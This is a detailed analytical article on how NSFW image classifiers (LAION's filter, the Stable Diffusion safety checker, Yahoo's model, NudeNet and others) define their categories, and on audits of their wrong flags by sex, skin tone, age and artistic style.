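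The filter then learns to predict $y(I)$ from $e(I)$. Since $e(I)$ already implicitly contains the label, the filter can do well by learning which keywords CLIP scores as similar to which pictures.

Suppose people on the web often write "sexy" beside photographs of women in swimsuits and "beach" beside photographs of men in trunks. CLIP would then place the photographs of women near "sexy" and those of men near "beach". A keyword search would bring the photographs of women into the NSFW examples and might bring those of men into the neutral ones. The filter would learn to treat whatever distinguishes the two groups in CLIP's embeddings as a sign of NSFW content, even if nobody had decided that a woman's swimsuit is indecent.

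Schuhmann and colleagues had also used CLIP to select the pictures for LAION-5B, which they say includes LAION-400M. They discarded every English pair whose picture and caption had a cosine similarity below 0.28. They acknowledge that this selection carries over biases from the web and may amplify them.

The pictures from WikiArt and Danbooru weren't selected by CLIP, although somebody still had to decide which of them were harmless, and the paper doesn't specify who did. In his guide to the filter, Schuhmann describes the training data as "not fully manually annotated", which suggests that people checked at least some of it. CLIP is also quite good at recognising pornography, so labels that depend on it will often be right. But where CLIP is wrong, the labels it chose will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and training cannot correct them.

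People checked only the test pictures in full. LAION used no paid crowdworkers to curate LAION-5B, so this work probably fell to its volunteers and researchers. Beaumont reports that people disagreed even about what counts as a watermark, such as small transparent text at the bottom of a picture. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured such disagreement in *UnsafeBench*, for which three of them labelled 12,932 pictures as safe, unsafe or unidentifiable, with sexual content as one of 11 unsafe categories. Their agreement was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither Yahoo nor LAION has published a comparable figure for its labels.

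### Two models, two sets of results

Schuhmann and colleagues tested the EfficientNet on 1,000 hand-inspected pictures from each of the five classes. They report that it detected 96.45 percent of NSFW pictures and wrongly discarded 7.96 percent of harmless ones.

In a separate test, the CLIP-based filter was 96.1 percent accurate on a balanced set of 3,000 manually labelled pictures, according to Beaumont. That amounts to 117 mistakes, but he doesn't say how many were missed pictures and how many were wrong flags. If half of the pictures were harmless, the false positive rate could range from zero (every mistake was a miss) to 7.8 percent (every mistake was a wrong flag). It would therefore be wrong to apply the EfficientNet's rate of 7.96 percent to the CLIP-based filter, which is the one people download.

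Sources also disagree about what LAION trained the released filter on. *DataComp* (2023), which assembled another huge collection of web pictures, gives the number as 682,000, the total of the five classes above. Leu and colleagues list about 242,000 pictures from LAION-5B and note that LAION doesn't specify how it chose them, while Qu and colleagues list a subset of LAION-400M. The LAION-5B paper is ambiguous, because it introduces the 682,000 pictures right after the move to the CLIP-based model but then describes only the EfficientNet's training. The simplest reading is that LAION trained both models on them. Counting the entries in the file of training embeddings that Schuhmann released would probably settle the matter. Until then, the 14 percent share of "sexy" pictures is certain for the EfficientNet's training data but only likely for the filter's.

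The *DataComp* researchers retrained the CLIP-based filter with a modified design, on what they describe as the same data, and raised its accuracy on LAION's test pictures from 96.1 to 97.4 percent. The retrained filter matches LAION's labels slightly more often, but those labels still define the category.

### How a good test result can lead to mostly wrong removals

On the web, unlike in LAION's test sets, harmless pictures far outnumber NSFW ones. If $p$ is the share of pictures that are NSFW, $d$ the share of those that a classifier detects and $f$ its false positive rate, then the share of removals that are mistakes is

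$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pd}$$

Take one million web pictures, of which 3 percent are NSFW, and remove everything that the EfficientNet flags:

| | LAION's test set | One million web pictures |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW pictures | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmless pictures | 2,000 | 970,000 |
| NSFW pictures removed | about 2,890 | about 28,900 |
| Harmless pictures removed | about 160 | about 77,200 |
| Share of removals that are mistakes | 5% | 73% |

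The model and its error rates are the same in both columns, but one in twenty removals is a mistake on the test set, compared with almost three in four on the million web pictures.

The DiffusionDB researchers compared the flags of LAION's EfficientNet with human labels and found that people had labelled only 31.5 percent of the flagged pictures NSFW. This shows that most of the model's flags can be wrong outside LAION's own test. It doesn't confirm the 73 percent, because the pictures came from an image generator and the labellers may have defined NSFW differently from LAION.

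The assumption that 3 percent of web pictures are NSFW comes from LAION's CLIP-based filter. According to Beaumont, the filter gave a probability above 0.5 to 2.9 percent of the English part of LAION-5B, 3.3 percent of the part in other languages and 3 percent of the rest. He warned that the true share might be lower. These figures describe the 2022 dataset, which LAION has since revised as Re-LAION-5B. *DataComp* reports that Google's SafeSearch rated 3.5 percent of 40,000 random pictures from Common Crawl, the web archive that LAION also used, as likely or very likely to be adult. Using 3.5 percent instead of 3 percent in the formula lowers the share of mistaken removals only from 73 to 69 percent. But both estimates come from classifiers rather than human counts, and two classifiers can flag similar shares of the web without flagging the same pictures.

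The 73 percent figure doesn't apply to the released filter. At the EfficientNet's false positive rate of 7.96 percent, the filter would have wrongly flagged 7.7 percent of LAION's dataset, but it flagged only 3 percent in total. Either it makes fewer mistakes than the EfficientNet or ordinary web pictures are easier to classify than the test pictures. The second explanation is quite plausible, because half of the harmless test pictures were drawings, whereas the harmless examples that Schuhmann and colleagues picked at random from LAION-5B include a notebook, a BMW and a grinder. If web pictures are easier, 73 percent may be too high for the EfficientNet as well. The released filter could still be wrong often. If 2 percent of the pictures were NSFW and it found them all, one flag in three would be a mistake.

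All of these calculations accept LAION's labels, so they count the removal of a "sexy" picture as correct. The *DataComp* researchers reviewed a similar category, the pictures that Google rated likely or very likely to be racy, and found that each was harmless, suggestive without being explicit, or already on the list of adult pictures. They therefore used only Google's adult rating to check their retrained filter, although the filter had learned from labels that count "sexy" as NSFW. Anyone who wants to remove only pornography would have to count some of the 28,900 correct removals in the example as mistakes, and LAION hasn't published the figures needed to work out how many.

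## How seventeen phrases define the Stable Diffusion safety checker's category

Stable Diffusion's safety checker defines its category with 17 short phrases instead of labelled pictures. Anyone can read the phrases in a few seconds, so they are easier to examine than Yahoo's withheld training pictures. But the checker uses CLIP to measure how close a picture is to each phrase, and the result depends on the web captions OpenAI used to train CLIP, which the checker's makers did not control.

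### The rule in the code

The checker uses a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14, and the thresholds for its 17 phrases range from 0.18 to 0.22. These thresholds are far below the 0.75 in the swimmer example because real CLIP models give even a picture and a fitting caption a fairly low similarity. LAION's cut-off for English captions was only 0.28, though LAION used a smaller CLIP model.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, publishes the checker's code as part of Diffusers, its library for image generators. The code flags a picture $I$ if

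$$\cos(e(I), c_k) - t_k + a > 0 \quad \text{for at least one phrase } k$$

where $e(I)$ is the picture's embedding, $c_k$ the embedding of phrase $k$, $t_k$ that phrase's threshold, and $a$ an adjustment that is normally 0. A comment in the code tells developers that they can raise $a$ for a stronger filter, at the cost of blocking more harmless pictures.

The checker doesn't add up weak evidence, so a picture that falls just short of all 17 thresholds passes. Exceeding any one of them, even by 0.001, gets a picture blacked out. Each extra phrase therefore gives a harmless picture another chance to be wrongly flagged. If every phrase wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of harmless pictures and the mistakes were independent, the checker would wrongly flag $1 - 0.995^{17}$, or about 8 percent. The real total would be lower, because "nude" and "naked" will mostly flag the same pictures.

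### What the phrases name

Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases and thresholds. The table uses the exact wording that they later confirmed:

| Kind of phrase | Phrases, with thresholds |
|---|---|
| Nudity and sex in general | "sexual" (0.18); "nude", "naked", "fuck" (0.19); "sex" (0.21); "naked child" (0.22) |
| Body parts | "dick", "vagina" (0.19); "areola" (0.20); "nipples", "visible nipples", "naked breast" (0.21) |
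| Genres and warnings | "porn", "nsfw", "explicit content", "uncensored" (0.19); "18+" (0.21) |

All 17 concern sex or nudity. None concerns violence, so a picture of a murder is outside the category however gruesome it is.

Amazon and Hive wrote separate rules for female nipples, but the checker's makers didn't. "Naked breast" suggests a woman, but "nipples" and "areola" apply to everybody. Whether CLIP scores a picture of a shirtless man above the threshold for "nipples" depends on how often people on the web wrote that word beside pictures of men.

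Most of the phrases in the last row don't describe anything visible. People use "uncensored" and "18+" to label pictures, videos and posters, including plenty of material without any nudity, such as interviews and concert listings.

"Naked child" has the highest threshold, probably because half of the phrase fits any picture of a child, so ordinary family photographs already score fairly high on it and a lower threshold would black out many of them. The thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how seriously the makers took each phrase. *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert's text for Stable Diffusion's model card, says each phrase has a "hand-engineered weight", which presumably means that somebody set the thresholds by trial and judgement. CompVis, the research group that shared the checker, repeats in its model card OpenAI's warning that CLIP's biases can depend heavily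 on which categories a developer includes and leaves out, and the checker's developers included only sexual ones.

### Lower thresholds near "young girl"

The code also contains three "special care" phrases: "little girl" (threshold 0.19), "young girl" (0.20) and "young child" (0.22). If a picture is close enough to one of these, the adjustment $a$ rises from 0 to 0.01, which in effect lowers the other 17 thresholds by 0.01. A match with one of these three phrases doesn't black out the picture by itself.

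Take a picture whose similarity to "nude" is 0.185, against a threshold of 0.19, and suppose it's well short of the other phrases. Normally the sum is 0.185 − 0.19 = −0.005, and the picture passes. If the picture also exceeds the threshold for "young girl", the sum becomes 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.005, and the checker blacks it out. (Rando and colleagues describe this correctly in their main text, but their step-by-step outline of the code has it backwards, with the lower thresholds for pictures that are *not* near a special-care phrase.)

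The stricter rule is presumably meant to stop sexual pictures of children, but two of its three phrases name girls and none names boys. A picture of a boy on a beach gets the stricter rule only if it is close enough to "young child", or if CLIP places it near one of the phrases about girls. The definition itself therefore treats girls and boys differently, though much less visibly than Amazon's "Exposed Female Nipple" does. The phrases about girls may also affect adults, because people on the web often call grown women girls. If CLIP learned that usage, some pictures of young women will get the thresholds meant for children. Nobody seems to have tested how often this happens.

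### A list that users could not read

Users who opened the checker's files in 2022 found the phrases only as embeddings. The 768 numbers in an embedding don't reveal its phrase, but anyone can test a guess by embedding it and checking whether its similarity to a stored embedding is 1. Rando and colleagues tested common English words, swear words, names of body parts and names of Reddit forums, which took about a minute on a rented processor. They also guessed some multi-word phrases by hand, and recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly. For one of the other two, their best guess was "naked person", with a similarity of 0.93. The actual phrase was "naked child", so CLIP can give two phrases very similar embeddings even when they differ in the most important word.

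The developers gave more than one reason for hiding the list. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users the explicit words. natolambert's text for the model card instead says that hiding the phrases makes the filter less likely to be reverse-engineered. In the discussion below that text, a user asked for at least broad hints about what the checker detects "besides nudity", so that people could tell whether it blocked too little or too much for their purpose. The list shows that, besides nudity, the checker detects only sexual content.

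Rando and colleagues accept that sparing users explicit words is a valid aim, but think keeping the list secret did more harm than good. A developer who assumed that a "safety checker" covers violence could not learn otherwise from the documentation, and so had no reason to add a second filter. They also point out that a hidden list could be used for censorship. This objection applies even to such a short list, because a phrase naming a politician or a religious symbol would have looked like any other row of numbers.

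After Rando and colleagues published, somebody told them that the plain list of phrases was already public, in a settings file in the LAION repository where Schuhmann released LAION's own filter. The file doesn't mention Stable Diffusion, and the developers hadn't pointed to it when a user asked them directly for the phrases. The file contains five special-care phrases, but the checker uses only three, and Rando and colleagues could not explain the difference.

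### Harmless pictures that the checker blacked out

Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. The checker blacked out 8 of the 15 results, although none was sexually explicit. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", the checker blacked out none of the pictures. All the blocked Trump pictures in their paper exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+". These phrases are warnings rather than descriptions of bodies, so the checker may have blocked the pictures because of what people write beside pictures of Trump, such as satire or "uncensored" political commentary, and not because of how much skin they show.

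The prompt for "a woman" never set off the checker, though it should have at least once if the checker simply flagged every woman in swimwear. But Rando and colleagues don't say how many pictures they made for the other subjects, and after 15 pictures without a flag, the true rate could still be almost 20 percent.

Other examples are harder to explain. Two abstract images by a Twitter user, Hannu Töyrylä, both exceeded the threshold for "nude" and matched a special-care phrase, and one also exceeded the threshold for "vagina". Boykis reports in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* getting a black square instead of a picture of dolphins. The checker also flagged one of the pictures made from a prompt for a toy cat "flying a plane", according to *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a post on the forum of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning.

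Users in this position can't easily find out what went wrong. The code records which phrases' thresholds a picture exceeded, but it tells the user only whether the picture was flagged and suggests trying another prompt or random seed.

These cases show that the checker makes odd mistakes, but they are little evidence of how often it is wrong, because people post the odd ones. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023), a paper on reducing inappropriate content in generated pictures, rejects the checker as a measuring instrument because of its "high false positive rate", but accepts it as a way to warn users. This distinction is sensible, because an unnecessary black square wastes a few seconds of a user's time, while the same mistake in an experiment becomes an error in the result. Finding out whether the checker wrongly flags pictures of women more often requires running it on a large set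 of harmless photographs, as Leu and colleagues later did.

### What a phrase brings with it from web captions

On the web, "nude" commonly means undressed, but shops also use it as a colour name for lipstick, tights and shoes. CLIP's text encoder was trained on captions of both kinds, and the checker uses its embedding of the word alone, with no surrounding sentence to indicate the meaning. The stored embedding therefore probably reflects a mixture of everything that appeared with the word, and a picture can be close to it for reasons unrelated to nudity.

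CLIP can also learn from captions to associate a word with one sex, as with "sexy" in LAION's keyword searches, so "naked" may end up close even to pictures of dressed women. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how closely CLIP follows its captions in this respect. Using automatic labels for people's apparent sex, they computed the share of women in the LAION-400M pictures whose captions contained each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor". They then measured how much closer each word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men in CLIP models trained on the same collection. In one such model, a linear fit based on the share of women accounted for 57 to 71 percent of the variation in this difference between words, depending on the test pictures.

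That link is strong, but it doesn't transfer directly to the checker, because OpenAI trained ViT-L/14 on a different collection of web pictures. Girrbach and colleagues also found a weaker link for a second list of words, which had more adjectives. Adjectives often appear in captions that aren't about people, and the checker's phrases include the adjectives "nude", "naked" and "sexual".

### Tests of CLIP for sexual objectification

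The closest evidence on sexual words comes from *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which tested nine CLIP models, including the checker's ViT-L/14, for sexual objectification. Psychologists use this term for treating a person as a body or a collection of body parts and disregarding human qualities such as emotions.

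For one experiment they collected Google Images results for female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives, 20 pictures of each, and left out anything suggestive. For each picture $w$ they computed

$$s(w) = \text{mean} \cos(w, \text{sex phrases}) - \text{mean} \cos(w, \text{job phrases})$$

The sex phrases described somebody to kiss, undress or have sex with, and the job phrases included "physician" and "surgeon". The effect size $d$ is the average $s$ for women minus the average $s$ for men, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ across all the pictures. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

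| | Science | Medicine | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant effect, out of nine | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| $d$ for ViT-L/14 | −0.07 | 1.11 | 0.68 |

For ViT-L/14, the effect is significant in medicine, where it is the largest of any model, and in business, but there is none in science. This doesn't show that the checker is more likely to flag a female doctor than a male one, because $s(w)$ involves a subtraction. If CLIP placed women farther from "surgeon" than men but equally far from the sex phrases, $d$ would still be positive. The checker doesn't subtract anything, so only the first half of $s(w)$ affects its decisions, and Wolfe and colleagues don't report that half separately. The effect size is also in standard deviations. If one standard deviation were 0.01 in similarity, an effect of 1.11 would be about as large as the whole special-care adjustment, but if it were 0.001,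 few pictures would be classified differently.

In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues used standard photographs of ten white women from the waist up, with the same emotional expressions in a black shirt and in a black bra. They compared how well the photographs matched phrases such as "angry woman" and the same phrases without the emotion. In seven of the nine models, the phrases for anger matched the photographs in a shirt significantly better than those in a bra when the anger was clearly visible. The same was true of clearly visible sadness in five models. A captioning program built on another CLIP model also mentioned emotions less than half as often for the photographs in a bra.

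ViT-L/14, however, was one of the exceptions. Its effects were small and not significant for anger and sadness (0.20 to 0.33), and large in the opposite direction for clearly visible happiness (−1.08), so this part of the evidence shouldn't count against the checker. The photographs also show only women, so the experiment can't establish that undressed men would fare any better.

Wolfe and colleagues also generated pictures of teenagers with Stable Diffusion and VQGAN-CLIP, which uses CLIP to steer the picture towards the prompt. The prompts stated only age and sex. A five-class NSFW classifier labelled up to 73 percent of the VQGAN-CLIP pictures of girls as sexualised, and up to 42 percent of the Stable Diffusion ones. The share for boys never exceeded 9 percent. A skewed classifier could have produced this gap, so two of the researchers labelled 200 of the VQGAN-CLIP pictures by hand, and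 both judged more of them to be sexualised than the classifier had. The Stable Diffusion figures are harder to interpret because they appear to include pictures that the safety checker had blacked out, and the checker is stricter with pictures near "young girl".

### Where the checker still runs

The checker belongs mainly to the first generation of Stable Diffusion, whose model card recommends using the model with the checker. Later versions don't load it by default. On Hugging Face's forum, a reply to samulik's question *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* says that version 2.1's configuration doesn't include the checker and that users have to load it themselves. A reply in another thread there, *SDXL Safety Checker*, confirms that the Diffusers software for SDXL, a later and larger model, also leaves it out.

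Developers can still attach the safety checker to either model with a few lines of code. Bumblebee, a library for the programming language Elixir, has its own version, which loads the same stored embeddings. According to Stability AI's *Stable Safety*, for the versions of Stable Diffusion that the company developed alone, it instead removes unsafe pictures from the training data. Some filter still has to decide which pictures are unsafe, but users don't see a black square when it makes a mistake.

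## Audits that count wrong flags on ordinary photographs and on art

Leu and colleagues ran three classifiers on thousands of photographs that should not be flagged, and counted how many were. The classifiers were LAION's filter, the Stable Diffusion safety checker, and a five-class network trained on pictures from alex000kim's scraper. The researchers chose these three because others already used them to clean datasets or block generated pictures.

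### The photographs and a control without people

The photographs came from two collections in which earlier researchers had labelled people's apparent sex and skin tone. Conceptual Captions is Google's collection of about 3 million captioned pictures, gathered from the web by a program, and some of them also have labels for apparent age. MSCOCO has about 200,000 pictures with captions and object labels. Leu and colleagues kept only pictures in which everybody had the same label, so a photograph of a man and a woman together counted for neither sex. That left 4,037 pictures of women and 7,069 of men from Conceptual Captions, and 3,611 of women and 8,017 of men from MSCOCO.

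The control set was 11,685 pictures from PASS, a collection without any people. LAION's filter flagged one of them, the five-class network flagged 10 and the safety checker flagged 131. On the 11,106 pictures from Conceptual Captions, the counts rose to 834, 68 and 520 respectively. LAION's filter therefore almost never goes wrong unless the picture contains a person.

The safety checker flagged 1.12 percent of the pictures without people and 1.24 percent of the MSCOCO photographs, so many of its mistakes on MSCOCO may have nothing to do with the people in them. It flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts, while neither of the other classifiers flagged the pictures that showed only food. Leu and colleagues, who thought that the checker's 17 phrases were still secret, guessed that some of them described things shaped like these foods. Their guess is plausible, because the list that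 Rando and colleagues had recovered includes two words for genitals.

The paper misprints the five-class network's error rate on the control pictures as 0.397 percent, but 10 wrong flags in 11,685 pictures is 0.086 percent. By the corrected figure, the network was about five times as likely to flag an MSCOCO photograph as it was to flag a picture without people, though Leu and colleagues describe the two rates as similar.

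### Wrong flags on women and on men

| Classifier | Photographs | Women flagged | Men flagged | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's filter | Conceptual Captions | 18.53% | 0.66% | 17.87 | 28 to 1 |
| LAION's filter | MSCOCO | 5.12% | 0.80% | 4.33 | 6.4 to 1 |
| Five-class network | Conceptual Captions | 1.25% | 0.21% | 1.04 | 5.9 to 1 |
| Five-class network | MSCOCO | 0.83% | 0.24% | 0.59 | 3.5 to 1 |
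| Safety checker | Conceptual Captions | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.43 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Safety checker | MSCOCO | 1.25% | 1.24% | 0.01 | 1 to 1 |

The rate is higher for women in every row, but the gap varies enormously, from a ratio of 28 to 1 in one row to a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point in another. Saying only that NSFW classifiers wrongly flag women more often leaves out this variation.

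The percentages in the last row correspond to 45 flagged pictures of women and 99 of men. With so few flags, the true gap could be about 0.4 points in either direction, but even that would be far smaller than any gap LAION's filter produced. The checker's gap on Conceptual Captions is also small, but it is more than three times its standard error, so chance probably doesn't explain it.

The figures for LAION's filter on Conceptual Captions are slightly inconsistent. The two rates imply about 795 flags in total, but the paper reports 834. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because even if all 39 unaccounted-for flags fell on men, the men's rate would rise to only 1.2 percent.

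Leu and colleagues also looked at the few men the classifiers flagged, and report that many had traits people associate with femininity or gender nonconformity. They don't give a count, so this is only their impression. If it's right, the classifiers respond to signs of femininity and not only to women.

### Why the gap may be largest for LAION's filter

Part of the difference between LAION's filter and the five-class network may come from how the audit scored them, though this is an inference that Leu and colleagues don't test. LAION's filter counts "sexy" pictures as NSFW, but the audit used only the porn score for the five-class network. If that network confidently classified a photograph of a woman as "sexy", the audit didn't count the photograph as flagged. Both classifiers could therefore be similarly prone to classifying women as "sexy", even though the audit counted this only for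 LAION's filter.

It would be easy to test this by running the network on the same photographs again and using the sum of its porn, hentai and sexy scores, as the DiffusionDB researchers did. If the rate for women rose sharply and the rate for men barely changed, the choice of score would explain much of the difference.

CLIP alone doesn't fully explain the gap between women and men. LAION's filter and the safety checker both use CLIP ViT-L/14, so they receive the same kind of embedding for each photograph, but on Conceptual Captions the filter's gap is almost 18 points and the safety checker's is 1.4. A classifier using these embeddings evidently can treat women and men very differently, but it doesn't have to. The labels LAION used to train its filter probably matter a lot.

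### Skin tone and age

All three classifiers wrongly flagged pictures of lighter-skinned people more often than pictures of darker-skinned people. On Conceptual Captions, LAION's filter wrongly flagged 8.35 percent for lighter skin and 1.91 percent for darker skin. The rates were 5.19 and 1.62 percent for the safety checker, and 0.73 and 0.10 percent (a single picture) for the five-class network. On MSCOCO, each classifier's rate was about twice as high for lighter skin. Leu and colleagues advise caution because they had roughly eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people.

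They don't divide the pictures by sex and skin tone at once, so the gap between skin tones could reflect a larger share of women in the lighter-skinned group. That is unlikely to be the full explanation for LAION's filter. If its flags depended only on sex, women would have to appear in 43 percent of the lighter-skinned pictures and only 7 percent of the darker-skinned ones to produce these rates, which is possible but would be surprising.

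Fewer wrong flags do not necessarily mean better treatment. A classifier that is bad at recognising darker-skinned bodies would wrongly flag fewer pictures of them and miss more of the pictures it is supposed to catch.

For age, the audit covers only Conceptual Captions:

| Classifier | 0–14 (745 pictures) | 15–29 (2,535) | 30–64 (2,980) | 65 and over (223) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-class network | 1.07% | 0.91% | 0.37% | 0% |
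| LAION's filter | 1.21% | 12.31% | 3.52% | 0% |
| Safety checker | 9.13% | 6.79% | 3.99% | 5.83% |

The paper's text doesn't match these numbers. According to the text, the five-class network and LAION's filter have their highest error rates for children, but in the table this is true of the network and the safety checker, while LAION's filter peaks between 15 and 29. The conclusion adds that the remaining classifier has its second-highest rate for children. This doesn't match the table either, where LAION's filter has its third-highest rate for children. The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped two names while writing, but only the original data could confirm it.

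Leu and colleagues say the reason for the children's high rates is unclear, but note that many of the flagged pictures show babies who are naked or wearing only a nappy. The audit ran the safety checker as its makers provided it, so if the table is right, the phrase "naked child" and the special-care rule in the checker's code could explain part of that classifier's rate. A flag on a naked baby may then follow from the checker's definition, even though the audit counts it as an error.

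### What the error rates depend on

The audit counts every flag as a mistake, but not every flagged picture was clearly harmless. Leu and colleagues mention that some had "a more sexually explicit tone", but don't say how many. This is a bigger concern for Conceptual Captions, because they describe its collection method as more lenient and suspect that it contains more NSFW-like pictures.

LAION's filter flagged about 748 women in Conceptual Captions. Unnoticed NSFW pictures could explain the whole gap between the error rates for women and men only if more than 700 of those flags were correct. If NSFW means pornography, that is very hard to believe, because about 18 percent of all the pictures of women would have to be pornographic. If it includes whatever LAION's keyword search for "sexy" retrieved, a good part of the flags could be correct by LAION's own labels. In that case, the audit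 measures both how often the filter misapplies LAION's category and how far that category departs from an ordinary idea of harmlessness.

The audit also used a single threshold for each classifier. At NVIDIA's lower default, LAION's filter would probably wrongly flag more images than the audit found, but one threshold isn't enough to tell whether the ratio between women and men would grow or shrink. Leu and colleagues publish average scores for each collection as a whole. Separate averages for women and men would have helped.

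The audit computes each group's rate separately, so the larger number of men doesn't bias the comparison. The small size of some groups matters more. Zero flags among 223 older people, for instance, is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.3 percent.

A harder problem is that the women and men in these photographs weren't doing the same things in the same clothes. If one collection had many pictures of women in evening dresses and men in suits, a filter that reacted only to bare shoulders would wrongly flag more women without responding to sex. Leu and colleagues' heat maps, which highlight women's faces, suggest that clothing isn't the whole explanation, but the error rates alone can't separate the effects of clothing and sex. The distinction makes little difference to a woman whose photograph is removed, but it determines what needs to be fixed in the filter.

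### Nude paintings and photographs that platforms had removed

With photographs of clothed people, few would defend a flag. Nude art is more contentious, because the nudity is real and the only question is whether it counts. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three classifiers on it: OpenNSFW2, which carries Yahoo's model; Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble; and NudeNet's classifier for whole pictures, which returns "safe" or "unsafe" instead of a list of body parts. They used three collections:

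- 143 works of contemporary art with nudity, all of which online platforms had removed between 2016 and 2023. About 80 artists had given them to Don't Delete Art, a campaign against such removals. Two thirds are photographs or photorealistic drawings.
- 3,173 works from WikiArt with the tags "female-nude" or "male-nude", about four times as many of women as of men.
- 3,043 pornographic pictures from 15 Reddit forums, all from October 2022 or later, so that the classifiers were unlikely to have seen them in training.

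Riccio and colleagues treat every artwork as safe and every picture from the pornographic forums as unsafe. They admit that this simplifies a dispute in which some philosophers hold that nothing can be both art and pornography and others disagree. Unlike Leu and colleagues, they can report misses as well as wrong flags:

| Method | Removed art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography missed |
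|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Yahoo's model | 47.9% | 35.8% | 5.3% |
| Bumble's Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 27.8% |
| CLIP with ten phrases | 15.3% | 2.1% | 17.2% |

Private Detector flags less art than NudeNet or Yahoo's model, so an audit that counted only wrong flags would have ranked it above both. But it also misses more than a quarter of the pornography, as the last column shows. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive towards nudity, not better at recognising art.

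The rates for the removed art don't apply to contemporary art in general, because the collection contains only works that a platform had already taken down. Yet each of the three classifiers passed more than half of these works. The platforms may have used stricter software, classifiers may have improved since, or the removals may have followed the platforms' own rules about art. Riccio and colleagues mention all three explanations but can't decide between them because the platforms don't disclose their systems.

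### Sex and style in the flags on art

On the WikiArt nudes, NudeNet flagged 8.3 percent of the works with women and 5.5 percent of those with men, and Private Detector flagged 7.7 and 4.5 percent. Both differences are statistically significant. Yahoo's model made by far the most wrong flags, but it flagged works with women and works with men at nearly the same rate (35.0 and 35.7 percent). It flagged works with women more often in art from before 1800 (50.8 against 42.0 percent), but works with men more often in art from 1800 to 1850 (55.7 against 45.5 percent).

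These gaps are much smaller than the one Leu and colleagues found for LAION's filter. Everybody in the WikiArt set is nude, so a classifier's output may depend less on other cues, such as sex, than it does when people are dressed. This is only a guess, because the two studies have no classifier in common.

The three classifiers disagreed on more than a third of the WikiArt works. All three flagged 81 works and all three passed 1,921. At least one woman appears in 75 of the 81, but many works in the collection show women, so this count alone doesn't establish that the classifiers flag images of women disproportionately.

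The painter matters as well. Eleven of the 81 are by Zinaida Serebriakova, who has 53 works in the collection, whereas three are by Amedeo Modigliani, who has 54. Riccio and colleagues take this as evidence that classifiers treat some styles more harshly. It's decent evidence, since chance alone would put fewer than two of Serebriakova's works among the 81 on average. But painters also differ in the poses and settings they choose. Among the removed contemporary works, those that all three classifiers flagged tend to have the body near the centre with little around it, so composition might account for some of the difference.

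### Adding phrases about art

Riccio and colleagues first tried to improve the three classifiers by training them further on WikiArt nudes and pornography. Each then correctly classified more than 95 percent of other pictures from those two collections, but the extra training mostly failed to help with the removed art. The share of that art that passed stayed at about 64 percent for NudeNet, rose from 52 to 58 percent for Yahoo's model and fell from 79 to 58 percent for Private Detector.

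They conclude that the picture alone may not contain enough information to tell art from pornography. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers may have learned to tell paintings from photographs, since the WikiArt works are largely paintings and the pornography came from Reddit. That would work very well on similar images but badly on the removed art, most of which is photographic or looks photographic.

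Their other remedy uses CLIP, without further training, to compare a picture with five phrases for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity" and "Adult Material", and five for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Human Form in Art". Each phrase counts toward its category with a weight that depends on its similarity to the picture, and the method assigns the picture to the category with more total weight. Unlike the safety checker, this method lets a nude painting pass if it is closer to the phrases about art.

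As the table shows, this method wrongly flagged less art than any of the classifiers, but it missed 17.2 percent of the pornography, about four times as much as NudeNet did. According to Riccio and colleagues, none of the missed pictures shows intercourse, and most show women in refined poses and lighting. CLIP may have learned what art photography usually looks like, which would lead it to miss pornography shot in a similar style.

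Riccio and colleagues describe the method as adding context through text, but that context is limited because the ten phrases are the same for every picture. The program isn't given the work's title, artist's name or caption. Its information about a particular picture still comes only from the pixels, so its success counts against the idea that pixels aren't enough. They report only overall results, so it is unclear whether the phrases reduce the gap between women and men.

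### What NudeNet misses

NudeNet's body-part detector, which researchers use to count nudity in generated pictures, performs very differently from the whole-picture classifier in the art study. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the detector on real pictures from NudeNet's own data and from LAION's, and on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. They counted a picture as nude if the detector found exposed breasts (male or female), genitals, buttocks or an anus.

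| Test pictures | Nude pictures found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| From NudeNet's own data | 49.9% | 99.0% |
| From LAION | 51.1% | 98.7% |
| Generated | 56.9% | 99.6% |

The detector is almost always right when it flags a picture, but it misses between 43 and 50 percent of the nude pictures. Its reported accuracy of about 75 percent on the real pictures implies that half of the test pictures were harmless and that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of those. It would look excellent by the standard that Leu and colleagues used.

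Q16, a CLIP-based classifier for harmful pictures in general, did far worse, finding only 5.8 percent of the generated pictures that showed nudity. A study that relied on it could report that an image generator had almost stopped producing nudity when little had changed.

NudeNet misses some nudity, so counts like those in *ScaleErasure* are too low. The ratio of female to male breasts in those counts is roughly right only if NudeNet misses women's and men's nudity equally often, and an overall miss rate doesn't show whether it does.

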